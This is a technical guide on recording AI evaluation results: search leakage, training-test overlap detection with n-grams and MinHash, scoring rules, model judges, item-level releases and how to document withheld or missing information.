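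Leakage may not account for the whole increase. The filter also removed schedules and speculation about later events, which a forecaster could legitimately have read at the time, and it kept only 40% to 43% of the search results. Some leaks also got through. An auditor model flagged 137 of 10,000 results that the filter kept (1.37%) for stating facts from after the search cutoff. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks among 1,000 results that the auditor had cleared. One leaked page can be enough to answer a question, so the share of affected answers could be higher than 1.37%.

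The date a result became public can matter more than the resolution date in the dataset. One question asked for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. Its resolution date was June 8, so the models could search for pages up to June 7, but a report naming the three drivers came out that day. On its low reasoning setting, GPT-5.3 Codex found the report and answered correctly in all three attempts. On its default setting, it didn't search and scored zero each time.

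For a test with a frozen document collection, the MRD's snapshot date is enough to show what the model could have found. Live search has no such snapshot, so the record needs the run date, the search provider, the rule for the search cutoff, the filter and its version, and preferably the saved queries and results. Telling the model to ignore later events does not replace these controls. Ma and colleagues cite studies in which such instructions did not reliably restore what a model would have known at the earlier date.

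### When the common slice can mislead

The rule assumes that the cutoffs are right. Developers often give only a month, and some give nothing. *Dated Data*, a 2024 study that Ma and colleagues cite, reports that a model's effective cutoff can also vary between sources and topics. A developer may have added newer text in a later stage of training. When a cutoff is undisclosed, the LiveMedBench team uses the model's release date instead. This is cautious, because a model can't have learned from text published after its release unless the developer has since updated it, but it may discard usable questions. An evaluator who doubts a cutoff can repeat the comparison with a later starting date and report whether the result changes.

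Test items with recent dates can contain old content. An examiner can reuse an old problem with different numbers, and a programming contest can include a puzzle that has been online for years. LiveK12Bench therefore claims only that adding new exam papers reduces contamination, not that it eliminates it. Finding reused items requires comparing the texts themselves.

Questions can also become harder or easier over time. In the invented example, Y's score falls by 4.2 points from the older questions to the newer ones, and X's falls by 18.3. Harder questions might explain the fall common to both models, but they don't easily explain why X's is so much larger. The larger fall is consistent with contamination, but the older questions may also have happened to cover subjects in which X is strong. A change in difficulty affects the comparison within the slice less, because both models answer the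 same questions there, but the result may not hold for other kinds of question.

Finally, the slice may be too small to separate the models. With 300 questions and three attempts at each, Ma and colleagues had 95% confidence intervals of about plus or minus four points, and they could not tell their two highest-scoring configurations apart. An evaluator should report the scores on the full set and on the slice, with the number of questions in each. The evaluator should also publish the item dates so that readers can draw a new slice when a newer model comes out.

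## Recording de-duplication and overlap with training data

Recent dates don't rule out overlap, so a record also needs the result of a search for the test questions in the training data. Reports often say only that the data is "de-duplicated", a word people use for three different operations:

| Operation | What it changes | Where to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing repeated documents from the training data | The model | With the model's details, in `additional_details` under EEE's `model_info` |
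| Removing text that occurs in both the training data and the test | The model or the test | With the result for that test, in the MRD's `leakage_overlap_auditing` section |
| Merging repeated results in a database | A later analysis | In the write-up of that analysis |

Developers remove repeated documents mainly because models tend to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the MRD, note that de-duplication makes a model less likely to reproduce its training data word for word, with little loss in its general ability to predict text. But it removes only the extra copies, so a de-duplicated training set can still contain every question in the test. The MRD template's `dedup_strategy` field describes the search index, so a developer has to add a separate field for the training data.

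A developer can deal with overlap between the training data and the test by deleting the matching documents before training, which changes the model. An evaluator can instead change the test by leaving the matching questions out of the score afterwards. The MRD's `exclusion_criteria` field is the place to record which was done. In EEE, the item-level file's `metadata` field can hold a flag for each affected question, next to its date.

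Some other formats record contamination only as a general weakness of a benchmark. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) puts it in a free-text list of known limitations, and its sample for HumanEval includes a warning that the test cases are public. Reuel and colleagues attach risk tags to whole benchmarks. Such warnings apply equally to every model, so they can't show whether one model was trained on more of the test than another.

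EEE's validator flags two records as likely duplicates if they have the same model, benchmark, metric and evaluator. Batzner and colleagues leave it to the analyst to decide whether to merge them, and plan to supply code for common merging rules. Matching model names is risky. Reuel and colleagues give "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as variants of one model's name, but only "gpt-4-0613" specifies a version, so merging all three could combine results from different models. Analysts should therefore publish the merging rule they use.

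### Finding shared text

The simplest way to detect overlap is to look for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens, that occur in both the test items and the training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes such a search. The developers split each test item into a question, an answer and, for some items, a passage. They built an index of the items' 8-grams and checked every training document against it. When a document matched, the software extended the match one token at a time to find its full length.

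Other developers search for overlap differently. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on compact models for robots and similar devices, describes a search for 5-grams that gives more weight to rare ones and also compares the answers. OpenAI compared characters instead of tokens for GPT-4. Searching for shorter n-grams catches more altered copies but also flags more coincidental matches.

Jaccard similarity measures how much two texts have in common overall. If A and B are the sets of n-grams in the two texts, it is

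J = |A∩B| / |A∪B|

or the number of n-grams found in both texts divided by the number found in at least one. It ranges from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

The result depends heavily on the unit. For example, consider two invented sentences, "A train leaves Leeds at nine and arrives in York at ten" and the same sentence with "Hull" in place of "York". They share 10 of 12 distinct words, so J is 0.83, but only 7 of 13 distinct three-word runs, which gives a J of 0.54. With a threshold of 0.8, they are near-duplicates by single words but not by three-word runs. An 8-gram search would also match them, because their first nine words are the same.

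Jaccard similarity works poorly when one text is much longer than the other. Suppose a web page with 1,000 different n-grams quotes in full a test question that has 50. The Jaccard similarity is only 50/1,000, or 0.05, so a threshold of 0.8 would miss the copy. Jaccard similarity is therefore better for finding repeated web pages than for finding a short question inside a long page. For that, an evaluator can search the page for the question's n-grams, or divide the number of shared n-grams by the number in the question, which gives 1 in this case.

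### MinHash and banding

A million documents form about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare directly, so MinHash reduces each document to a short list of numbers. The software applies a hash function to every n-gram in a document and keeps the smallest result. If two documents have the same smallest result, it almost certainly came from an n-gram they share. Every distinct n-gram in the two documents is equally likely to give the smallest result, so the probability of a match is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number of distinct n-grams across both, which is J.

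The software repeats this with k hash functions and uses the share of matches to estimate J. The estimate has a standard error of √(J(1−J)/k). With k = 128 and a true similarity of 0.8, the standard error is 0.035, so most estimates fall between 0.73 and 0.87.

Comparing these lists for every pair would still take too long. Banding avoids this by dividing each list into b bands of r numbers, so that k = b × r. Two documents become a candidate pair if all the numbers in at least one band match. For a pair with similarity s, a given band matches with probability s^r. The probability that no band matches is (1−s^r)^b, so the search finds the pair with probability

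1 − (1−s^r)^b

The table applies this formula to two ways of dividing the same 128 numbers:

| Similarity of the pair | 16 bands of 8 | 32 bands of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 87% |
| 0.6 | 24% | 99% |
| 0.7 | 61% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With 16 bands of 8, the search finds about 95% of pairs at a similarity of 0.8 and about 6% of pairs at 0.5. With 32 bands of 4, it finds 87% of pairs at 0.5. Software usually calculates the similarity of each candidate pair afterwards and discards those below the threshold, so the extra candidates mainly add computing time. But this check can't recover a pair that banding missed. A record should therefore give k, b and r, and say whether the software checked the candidates.

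### What a usable entry contains

The MRD's checklist gives "MinHash Jaccard ≥0.8; Overlap ≤0.7%" as a sample entry for overlap. This is much better than "de-duplicated" because it includes a method, a threshold and an upper limit on the overlap. But it omits whether the software compared single words or longer runs of words, and whole documents or single questions. If it compared whole documents, it could have missed every test question quoted on a long page.

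The percentage is also ambiguous because it could refer to test questions or training documents. A figure of 0.7% could mean at most three questions in a 500-question test, or seven million documents in a training set of a billion. The template's figure of 1.2% for overlap between the training and test data has the same problem. The template also lists SimHash and a keyword search as example methods next to a Jaccard threshold, although neither computes Jaccard similarity.

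*K2-Horizon* reports contamination as a percentage of documents. The highest rate was 0.026%, in the data used to fine-tune the models on reasoning. Readers can't tell from this how much of any one test was affected. In a set of 10 million documents, 0.026% would be 2,600 documents, which might all contain the same famous question or might cover several small tests completely.

The developers searched the training data for items from 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 whose results they report. Anyone who runs one of the other 190 can't assume the data is free of its questions, even though the report describes a careful clean-up. The record has to list the benchmarks the removal covered.

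These are examples of vague and usable entries:

| Field | Vague entry | Usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Method | "De-duplicated" | Search for exact word sequences, ignoring case and punctuation |
| Unit | "Training data" | Each question, without its answer options, against each training document |
| Threshold | "Near-duplicates" | At least 13 consecutive words in common |
| Data searched | "Our corpus" | All pretraining and fine-tuning data for the released version |
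| Share | "Minimal" | 12 of 300 questions (4.0%) |
| Action | "Cleaned" | Questions flagged but kept, with scores given both ways |

The record needs a separate line for the data searched because developers train models in several stages. Finding no overlap in the pretraining data doesn't rule out test questions that entered during fine-tuning. *IronLLM* used n-grams to search the pretraining data but compared meaning for the fine-tuning data, so a single combined percentage would mix two definitions of overlap.

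### False matches and missed copies

A test question can share a phrase with a model's training data without appearing there itself. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) compared several tests with the Pile, an open training dataset from EleutherAI. Some matches were real leaks, including an MMLU question about subgroups in algebra. Others were the letters of the alphabet in order, the name of a camera lens and a quotation from a novel. One match with a law-school admission test consisted only of a stock opening, "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list". This suggests that the Pile contains similar exam questions, but not necessarily the same ones.

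A search for exact text also misses paraphrased copies. "A service from Leeds reaches York at ten after departing at nine" has the same content as the earlier train sentence, but they share no run longer than three words. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its search can't find paraphrased or translated items. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Yang and colleagues in which an n-gram search missed paraphrased test items that still raised scores. According to *LeakScale* (2026), the same study found that such a search could miss translations too.

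Comparing meanings can catch some of these copies. For the fine-tuning data, *IronLLM* describes a search that converts texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A match counts as contamination only if it also tests the same thing as the benchmark item, so a related question written independently does not count. Deciding whether two items test the same thing requires judgement, and another team could decide differently. A record should name the embedding model and explain the rule for accepting a match.

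A model can be exposed to a test without seeing a copy of its questions. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which classifies types of contamination, includes cases where the training data contains a test's source material or covers an event that the model is supposed to predict. A model can also learn a template. The paper cites work in which models did well on new word problems but often failed when researchers renamed the people or changed the numbers. An overlap of 0% therefore means only that a particular search found no matches.

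### How much overlap changes scores

There is good evidence that training on a test can greatly raise the score. *LeakScale* cites a 2023 experiment in which adding benchmarks to the training data sharply increased scores. The effect of a given percentage of overlap on a particular model is much harder to determine. The GPT-3 team had already faced this difficulty when it searched for overlap in its own training data.

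In the most striking case that Zhang, Klyman and colleagues describe, OpenAI reported a strong result for GPT-4 on programming problems from the site Codeforces and said there was no contamination. Someone later found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 but none of a set of more recent ones. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues conclude that overlap with the training data contributed significantly to the original result. That is plausible, since such a large gap is hard to explain by chance. But ten problems are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and the newer problems may have been harder.

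If a record includes item-level results, readers can check more directly by comparing a model's scores on flagged and unflagged questions. This isn't conclusive either, because widely copied questions may be easier or more typical than the rest, and a model might have answered them correctly without having seen them in training. Comparing several models on the same flagged questions helps, since an easy question should be easy for all of them.

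If a search flags 4% of a test's questions, the overlap it found can't have raised the score by more than four points. This limit holds only if the percentage refers to test questions, which is a good reason to report it that way.

### How many developers publish overlap figures

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues argue that developers who publish results on public tests should also publish overlap figures or the training data itself. They compare this to the expectation that statisticians report confidence intervals. To see how common it was, they examined one leading model from each of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024:

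| What the developer had published | Models |
|---|---|
| The training data | 4 |
| An overlap analysis, or a description of how it removed overlap before training | 5 |
| An analysis with too little detail about the method | 1 |
| No analysis | 20 |

Nine of the 30 therefore met the standard, three of them after the researchers contacted the developers. The standard was low, since the researchers did not judge the quality of the methods, and GPT-4 passed despite the Codeforces case. Apple passed because it had filtered its training data in advance, which the researchers treated as an implied overlap of zero. Filters can miss a lot, so a record should not list that zero as a measurement.

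The team also tried to get developers to calculate overlap using the same benchmarks, tools and scripts. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but most developers had little incentive to take part, and the effort failed. Figures from different developers are therefore hard to compare. Even one developer's figures for two of its own models can differ for no clear reason.

Later evidence does not suggest much improvement. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of how open AI companies are, still lists overlap reporting as a problem. The average overall transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. *K2-Horizon* and *IronLLM* show that some developers published their methods for measuring overlap in 2026. However, one used unweighted 8-grams and the other weighted 5-grams, so a lower percentage in one report would not show that its data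 was cleaner.

### When the training data is closed

An outsider can't search data that a developer keeps private. *Benchmark Contamination* concludes that for closed models the truthful entry is often "unknown". An evaluator should write that instead of 0%, and can add indirect evidence in separate fields:

| Evidence | Access required | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model completes a test item from its opening words | Outputs | A developer can train a model not to reveal its training data |
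| The model gives test items unusually high probabilities | Token probabilities | Seen and unseen text can look much the same |
| The model finds the original order of the items more probable than shuffled orders | Token probabilities | Misses paraphrases and items that the model saw one at a time |
| The model reproduces a canary string | Outputs | Many copies of a test don't include the string |

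A canary string is a unique piece of text that a benchmark's creators put in its files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. A model that reproduces the string was probably trained on text from those files, but it might only have been trained on a web page that discusses the string and contains no test questions.

*No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) describes two of several tests based on probabilities. One checks whether the whole item is unusually predictable to the model, and the other, Min-k% Prob, uses only the item's least predictable tokens. The paper also includes an n-gram search, which separates contaminated items from clean ones perfectly, but only because the researchers had put exact copies into the training data and could search it.

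These probability signals are often weak in practice. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which modern models' training text became hard to distinguish from other text. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) cites recent evidence that such signals may become much less informative at pretraining scale. According to *LeakScale*, later stages of training can make detection even harder.

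The test based on the order of items is statistically the soundest. A model that has never seen a benchmark's file should have no systematic preference for the original order over a random one, provided the original order follows no pattern. The test therefore gives a valid p-value, the probability of a preference at least this strong if the model hadn't seen the file. *Excess Separability* points out that the test detects exposure to the file as a whole, so it could miss a model that saw the questions separately on different web pages.

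None of these methods produces an overlap percentage. An evaluator who runs one should record its name and version, the number of items, the threshold and the result, and leave the overlap field as "unknown" even if the test finds nothing. Recording when the questions first became public and whether the answers were online is also useful, because readers can check both without the developer's help.

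### Flagged questions in the invented example

Suppose that, in the invented comparison, Developer X searches its training data for the 300 questions dated after both models' cutoffs and finds matches for 12. These could be old exam questions that someone reused in 2025. X's model answered 11 of the 12 correctly, and Y's answered nine.

| Recent questions | Model X | Model Y | X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
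| Flagged (12) | 11 (91.7%) | 9 (75.0%) | +16.7 points |
| Not flagged (288) | 189 (65.6%) | 196 (68.1%) | −2.4 points |
| All (300) | 200 (66.7%) | 205 (68.3%) | −1.7 points |

Without the flagged questions, X trails by 2.4 points instead of 1.7. That gap is still less than one standard error (about 3.9 points, calculated as before). If X had been as accurate on the flagged questions as on the others, it would have got about eight right instead of 11, so the overlap may have added about one point to its score on the 300 questions. But Y also did better on the flagged questions than on the rest, so they may just be easier.

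Developer X could record the search in the MRD's overlap section as follows. The last three fields are additions to the template:

```yaml
leakage_overlap_auditing:
  methods: ["exact match of 13-word sequences"]
  exclusion_criteria: "flagged items kept; scores given with and without them"
  impact_fraction:
    train∩test: 0.04
  fraction_unit: "test items"
  items_flagged: 12
  items_searched: 300
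```

The item-level file should also mark the 12 questions, so that others can recalculate both scores. The laboratory that tested Y has no access to Y's training data, so it has to record Y's overlap as unknown. This makes the corrected comparison slightly unfair to X, because it leaves out questions that X may have seen but keeps any that only Y saw. A developer that searches its data and publishes the result can therefore look worse than one that discloses nothing. Y's developer could fix this by running the same search and publishing the matches.

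## Recording how answers were scored

Two evaluators can put the same questions to a model, get the same answers back and still publish different scores, because they may differ in how they find the answer in the model's text, mark it, handle refusals and crashes, and average the results. *Scoring & Metrics*, the scoring guide for EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, describes defaults for many of these choices, so a user can make them without noticing. The entries below are only examples.

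| Field | Vague entry | Usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | "Accuracy" | The formula, or the metric's exact name in a stated harness version |
| Direction and range | None | Higher is better, from 0 to 1 |
| Averaging | "Mean" | Over all items, not over subjects |
| Answer extraction | "Regex" | The search pattern, and which match counts if there are several |
| Refusals | "Handled" | Counted as wrong, with the number of them |
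| Time-outs and invalid outputs | "Failed runs removed" | One retry, then counted as wrong, with the number of each |
| Attempts per item | "Multiple runs" | Five requested and five scored |
| Combining attempts | "Best result" | Mean of the five |

### Metric, direction and range

For multiple-choice tests, EleutherAI's harness computes three kinds of accuracy from the log-probabilities of the answer texts. `acc` compares the raw totals, `acc_norm` divides each total by the option's length in bytes, and `acc_mutual_info` adjusts for how probable the option would be without the question. A record that gives only "accuracy" could mean any of them.

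EEE's `metric_config` block records the direction, type and range of a score. The range shows whether 0.74 means 74% or less than one point out of 100. The block's `metric_id` field identifies the metric, but it had nine open comments in the EvalEval Coalition's July 2026 review, more than any other field. Until contributors agree on identifiers, writing out the formula too is safer.

### Finding the answer

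One sample rule in the harness guide extracts the digits that follow "The answer is". If a model writes "The answer is 1,250", the rule stops at the comma and extracts "1". The harness can ignore commas when it compares the answer with the key, but by then the other three digits are gone. The record therefore needs to include the extraction pattern and the order of the scoring steps.

The harness can also apply a strict rule and a looser one to the same outputs and report a score for each. A large gap between the scores suggests that the model often gives the right answer but not in the requested format. In EEE's item-level file, the `answer_attribution` field holds the extracted text, so a reader could see that a rule had extracted "1" from an output containing "1,250".

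### Refusals, time-outs and invalid outputs

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 10. It scores 80% if refusals count as wrong, and 88.9% if the evaluator leaves them out. On a test of harmful requests, a refusal may be the correct response.

Records should count failures separately by cause. A crash at the hosting company is not evidence of the model's ability, but an agent that runs out of time has failed the task under the rules of the test. EEE's item-level file has an optional `error` field for refusals, time-outs and service errors.

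### Several attempts at one item

Consider an invented question whose answer is 12. A model attempts it five times and answers 9, 12, 15, 12 and 20. Its score for this item depends on how the evaluator combines the attempts:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| First attempt only | 0 |
| Mean of all attempts | 0.4 |
| pass@2 | 0.7 |
| Most common answer (majority vote) | 1 |
| Best of five | 1 |

The pass@k metric estimates the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With n attempts, of which c are correct, it is

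pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Here that is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. Best of five gives full marks if any attempt is right, which requires the answer key. If a second model picks the best attempt instead, the record should identify that model. A majority vote also needs a rule for ties.

EleutherAI's harness scores only the first attempt by default, even if the user requests 64. HELM's settings for WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, specify five outputs per item, but Batzner and colleagues found only one in the published files. Their rerun stored five, so they were comparing one attempt with five. Evaluators should record how many attempts they scored as well as how many they requested.

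### Two perplexities from one loss

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. The software finds the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative logarithm of each and adds them up. This sum is the loss, L. Dividing L by the length of the text and taking the exponential gives the perplexity, but the length can be in tokens or in words:

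token perplexity = exp(L / number of tokens)

word perplexity = exp(L / number of words)

Batzner and colleagues compared token and word figures on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The token figures come from a script for GPTQ, a method of compressing models, and the word figures come from EleutherAI's harness.

| Model | Token perplexity | Word perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |
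| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |

According to Batzner and colleagues, the summed loss is the same in both columns. For Llama-2-7B, the loss is 1.70 per token (ln 5.47) and 2.17 per word (ln 8.79). Dividing the per-word loss by the per-token loss gives about 1.28 tokens per word. The same calculation for OPT-6.7B gives 1.05, so no single correction converts one column into the other for both models.

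Suppose someone compresses Llama-2-7B and measures a token perplexity of 6.0. The original model's token perplexity is 5.47, so compression made it slightly worse. Comparing 6.0 with a published "perplexity" of 8.79 for the original would wrongly suggest that compression improved the model.

A ratio of 1.05 is low for English text, so the two programs may have differed in more than the divisor, for example in how they split long texts. A model can read only a limited amount at once, and the first tokens of each piece are hard to predict because little text comes before them. Splitting a text into separate pieces therefore favours models that can read longer pieces, as Biderman and colleagues explain. Overlapping the pieces reduces this advantage but takes more computing, so the record should give the length of the pieces and the overlap.

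Token perplexity is also a poor way to compare models that divide text into tokens differently. Word perplexity and bits per byte, which is L / (number of bytes × ln 2), avoid this problem because the numbers of words and bytes in a text are the same for every model.

An EEE entry for the word figure could look like this, with other required fields left out:

```json
{
  "evaluation_name": "WikiText",
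  "metric_config": {"metric_id": "word_perplexity", "lower_is_better": true},
  "score_details": {
    "score": 8.7939,
    "details": {"formula": "exp(summed_loss / words)", "word_rule": "split at spaces"}
  }
}
```

The names under `details` are made up. The metric's full name and the formula prevent the mistake, because a program can block comparisons between `word_perplexity` and `token_perplexity`. The direction field would not help, since lower is better for both. The harness and dataset version let a reader check the rest, and the token and word counts would let them convert one perplexity to the other.

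### Answers graded by another model

A judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. It needs as full a description as the model under test:

| Field | Vague entry | Usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | "GPT-4" | A dated version, or the commit hash of an open model |
| Grading prompt | "Standard rubric" | The full text, including any reference answer |
| Settings | "Default" | Temperature, reasoning level, output limit and verdicts per answer |
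| Order of answers | "Pairwise" | Both orders, with a tie if the verdicts conflict |
| Failed verdicts | "Negligible" | Refusals and unreadable verdicts, counted separately |
| Agreement with people | "Validated" | The statistic, and the number of items from this test that people graded |

The sample factsheet that Bordes and colleagues wrote for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, reports 80% agreement with human preferences but identifies the judge only as GPT-4. EEE has an `llm_scoring` block for recording the judge and its prompt.

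Raw agreement can look better than it is when most answers pass. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of research agents, a DeepSeek judge and a Qwen judge both marked the same 9,874 checklist items. They agreed on 92.8%, but chance alone would produce 74.4%, so kappa is 0.72. The Qwen judge was more lenient, passing 88.0% of the items against DeepSeek's 82.1%. The ranking of the seven models was mostly the same under both judges.

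Rankings don't always survive a change of judge. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges assess 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The judges all used the same prompt. The answers came from nine systems, which form 36 pairs:

| Judge | Kappa with the votes | System pairs in a different order from the voters' ranking |
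|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 |

Only one user voted on each pair of answers, so some disagreement reflects individual taste. The table shows which judges share the voters' preferences, not which ones grade correctly. But a leaderboard based on Luna's verdicts would look very different from one based on Haiku's.

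Other studies found much less change. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a second judge regraded nine models' answers to cybersecurity tests and agreed with the first on 99.6% of verdicts. In *FinTrace* (2026), a test of financial agents, a new judge left the ranking of 13 models almost unchanged. The type of question probably explains part of the difference, since a judge has less discretion when checking a factual answer than when choosing between two chatbot replies. Rankings are also more stable when the models' scores are far apart. In *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which tests agents on office work, the ranking was least stable in the middle. Its developers advise against mixing scores from different judges in one leaderboard.

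Updating the judge can matter as much as replacing it. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed from one version to the next. The newer Qwen was more lenient than its predecessor, contrary to the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different justification for each. Rewording the prompt partly fixed this, and the model still distinguished between items in a code-review test.

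Zhang and Yang suggest first testing a new judge on a fixed set of items, which takes about 200 calls. If only the average score has moved, the evaluator can adjust the scores. If the order has changed, the old answers need regrading. If the judge gives nearly everything the same score, the evaluator shouldn't use it.

A judge model can give inconsistent verdicts even when its version is pinned. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) describes an unchanged rerun of Arena-Hard, a test that compares models' answers in pairs. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. According to *JudgeSense* (2026), rewording the grading prompt changes verdicts more than this kind of noise does. A judge's agreement with people on one test is also weak evidence that it will agree with them on another. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the judges that agreed most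 with people differed from benchmark to benchmark. Evaluators should therefore have people grade a sample of the answers from the test they are reporting.

### What readers can do with item-level results

Anyone with the stored outputs can apply a new scoring rule without rerunning the models. The cybersecurity study rescored 437,508 outputs this way. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning every result in EEE's database would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model and a judge. They assume very short questions and answers, so the cost for reasoning models and agents would be far higher.

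Stored outputs also expose scoring errors. On one HELM test, the published outputs for Pythia-6.9B were all empty, but when Batzner and colleagues reran the test, they got text that earned a low but non-zero score. In HELM's more detailed logs, each original output began with a new line, which the software treated as the end marker, leaving the answer empty.

Readers can also compare two models item by item. Models with equal scores may fail on different questions, which matters to a buyer who cares about one subject. Matching the results by item allows more sensitive statistical tests than comparing only the overall percentages.

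### Reasons to withhold them, and partial solutions

Publishing item-level results makes it easier to train models on the test set. Withholding only the questions may not help, because models often repeat them in their answers. Bordes and colleagues note that a private test set prevents direct optimisation but limits reproducibility. Developers can still tune their models to a private test set indirectly by submitting repeatedly, so the evaluator should record how often the questions change.

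Tests based on real work can reveal personal or commercial information. EnterpriseClawBench replaced names, customer identifiers, web addresses and sums of money with asterisks in its published examples. This protects the companies, but readers can't check a calculation without the amounts. Storage is also a problem, especially for agents' long logs.

An evaluator can choose between several levels of access:

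| What the evaluator releases | What readers can do | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, outputs and scores | Rescore, check extraction and compare items | That the files are genuine |
| Scores with a content hash for each item | Compare models item by item | The extraction and scoring |
| Full files for approved researchers only | Read the researchers' findings | The researchers and whoever selects them |
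| Overall score only | Compare percentages | Everything else |

A hash hides a long private text well but a short answer poorly, because anyone can hash the letters A to D and see which one matches. EEE's hash includes the correct answer, so someone who knows the prompt could find a secret answer by trying each option. Evaluators with private answer keys should hash only the question.

If the questions are already public, a release can be small. Han and Kim published the judges' verdicts with an identifier for each pair of answers, and readers can get the text from a fixed version of the Chatbot Arena dataset. For public benchmarks without personal data, the benefits of releasing everything usually outweigh the drawbacks.

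For a private test, a reasonable minimum is to publish scores with hashes and let at least one independent group check the scoring. The evaluator can also publish a checksum of the full file immediately and release the file once the questions are retired, so that readers can confirm the results haven't been changed in the meantime.

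## Recording what is missing or withheld

Even a careful evaluator leaves some fields empty, and readers can't tell why from the gap alone. Suppose a record gives no temperature. The harness may have compared the probabilities of the answer options, so the model never sampled any text and no temperature applied. The evaluator may have set one and then lost the log. The person who wrote the record may have copied the score from a paper without finding the setting. Or the developer may have kept it secret.

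What a reader should do next depends on the reason:

| Reason for the gap | Example | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | Temperature, when the harness only compares probabilities | Nothing, because no information is missing |
| Not recorded | Package versions that nobody saved | Rerun the test or allow for the uncertainty |
| Unknown to the person filing | A setting missing from the leaderboard they copied | Check the original source or ask the evaluator |
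| Withheld | A secret system prompt | Ask for access or an independent check |

"Not recorded" means nobody can now look up the answer, while "unknown to the person filing" means somebody else might have it. Usually only the evaluator can tell which is true. Someone copying a score from a paper should therefore enter "unknown", even if they suspect the developer is withholding the answer.

### A pattern for omissions

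An evaluator can keep the four reasons apart by listing the empty fields separately, with a status and an explanation for each. In the invented example, the laboratory that tested model Y could write:

```json
{
  "omissions": {
    "reasoning_budget": {
      "status": "not_applicable",
      "reason": "model Y has no reasoning mode"
    },
    "package_versions": {
      "status": "not_recorded",
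      "reason": "nobody saved the list"
    },
    "training_overlap": {
      "status": "unknown_to_filer",
      "reason": "only the developer can search the training data"
    },
    "cost": {
      "status": "withheld",
      "reason": "confidentiality agreement with the hosting company"
    }
  }
}
```

All the names are made up. The list could go in a separate file, linked from one of EEE's `additional_details` fields. A validator could then require every field on an agreed list to have either a value or an entry under `omissions`, but not both.

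A separate list also avoids writing "unknown" in fields that normally hold a number, such as temperature, where a word can break software that calculates with them. A placeholder such as 0 would be worse, since 0 is also a common real temperature.

A developer could still give a false reason, such as labelling a secret setting "not recorded", and the file would pass validation. But the pattern does require the developer to make a specific statement that others can later show to be wrong.

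### What the existing formats distinguish

None of the three main formats separates all four reasons:

| Format | Not applicable | Not recorded | Unknown to the person filing | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRD template | No | No | No | A list of fields with one reason |
| EEE 0.2.2 | Blank | Blank | Blank or "unknown" | Blank |
| Evaluation Cards | Software works it out for some settings | "Undisclosed" | "Undisclosed" | "Undisclosed" |

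Zhang and colleagues give the MRD's whole list of undisclosed fields a single `reason`, and their sample reasons all explain why information was withheld, not why it is missing. An evaluator who withholds the cost because of a contract and has also lost the random seed can't give each field its own reason, except by adding free text that software may not be able to interpret.

Batzner and colleagues designed EEE so that contributors leave out unknown settings instead of guessing. For the hosting platform, contributors left the field blank in 80.6% of the results and entered "unknown" in another 18.4%. Some of the blanks may come from tests on the evaluator's own computer, where a hosting platform does not apply, but the records don't show which ones.

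Evaluation Cards does the most to separate settings that don't apply from settings that are missing. The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* describes a check of eight setup items, some of which apply only to certain tests. The software does not check for a temperature or an output limit if the harness scored the answers from their probabilities, and it checks for a reasoning budget only if the run involved reasoning. If the record doesn't show whether the model reasoned, the software skips the budget. This avoids flagging a missing budget for runs that involved no reasoning, but it also lets a developer who never mentions reasoning omit the budget without being flagged.

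Some entries give only part of the information, such as a benchmark's name without a release number. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi class these as "partial" in their audit.

### Evaluation Cards

Evaluation Cards is a website that combines public results with information about the models and benchmarks, but does not run any tests. The scores and settings come from EEE. The benchmark descriptions come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, which uses a language model to write a structured summary from a benchmark's paper and online documentation, then uses software to check the summary against those sources. Two public catalogues supply facts about the models, such as release dates and sizes.

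The site calculates four signals from this material:

| Signal | Question | Method in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
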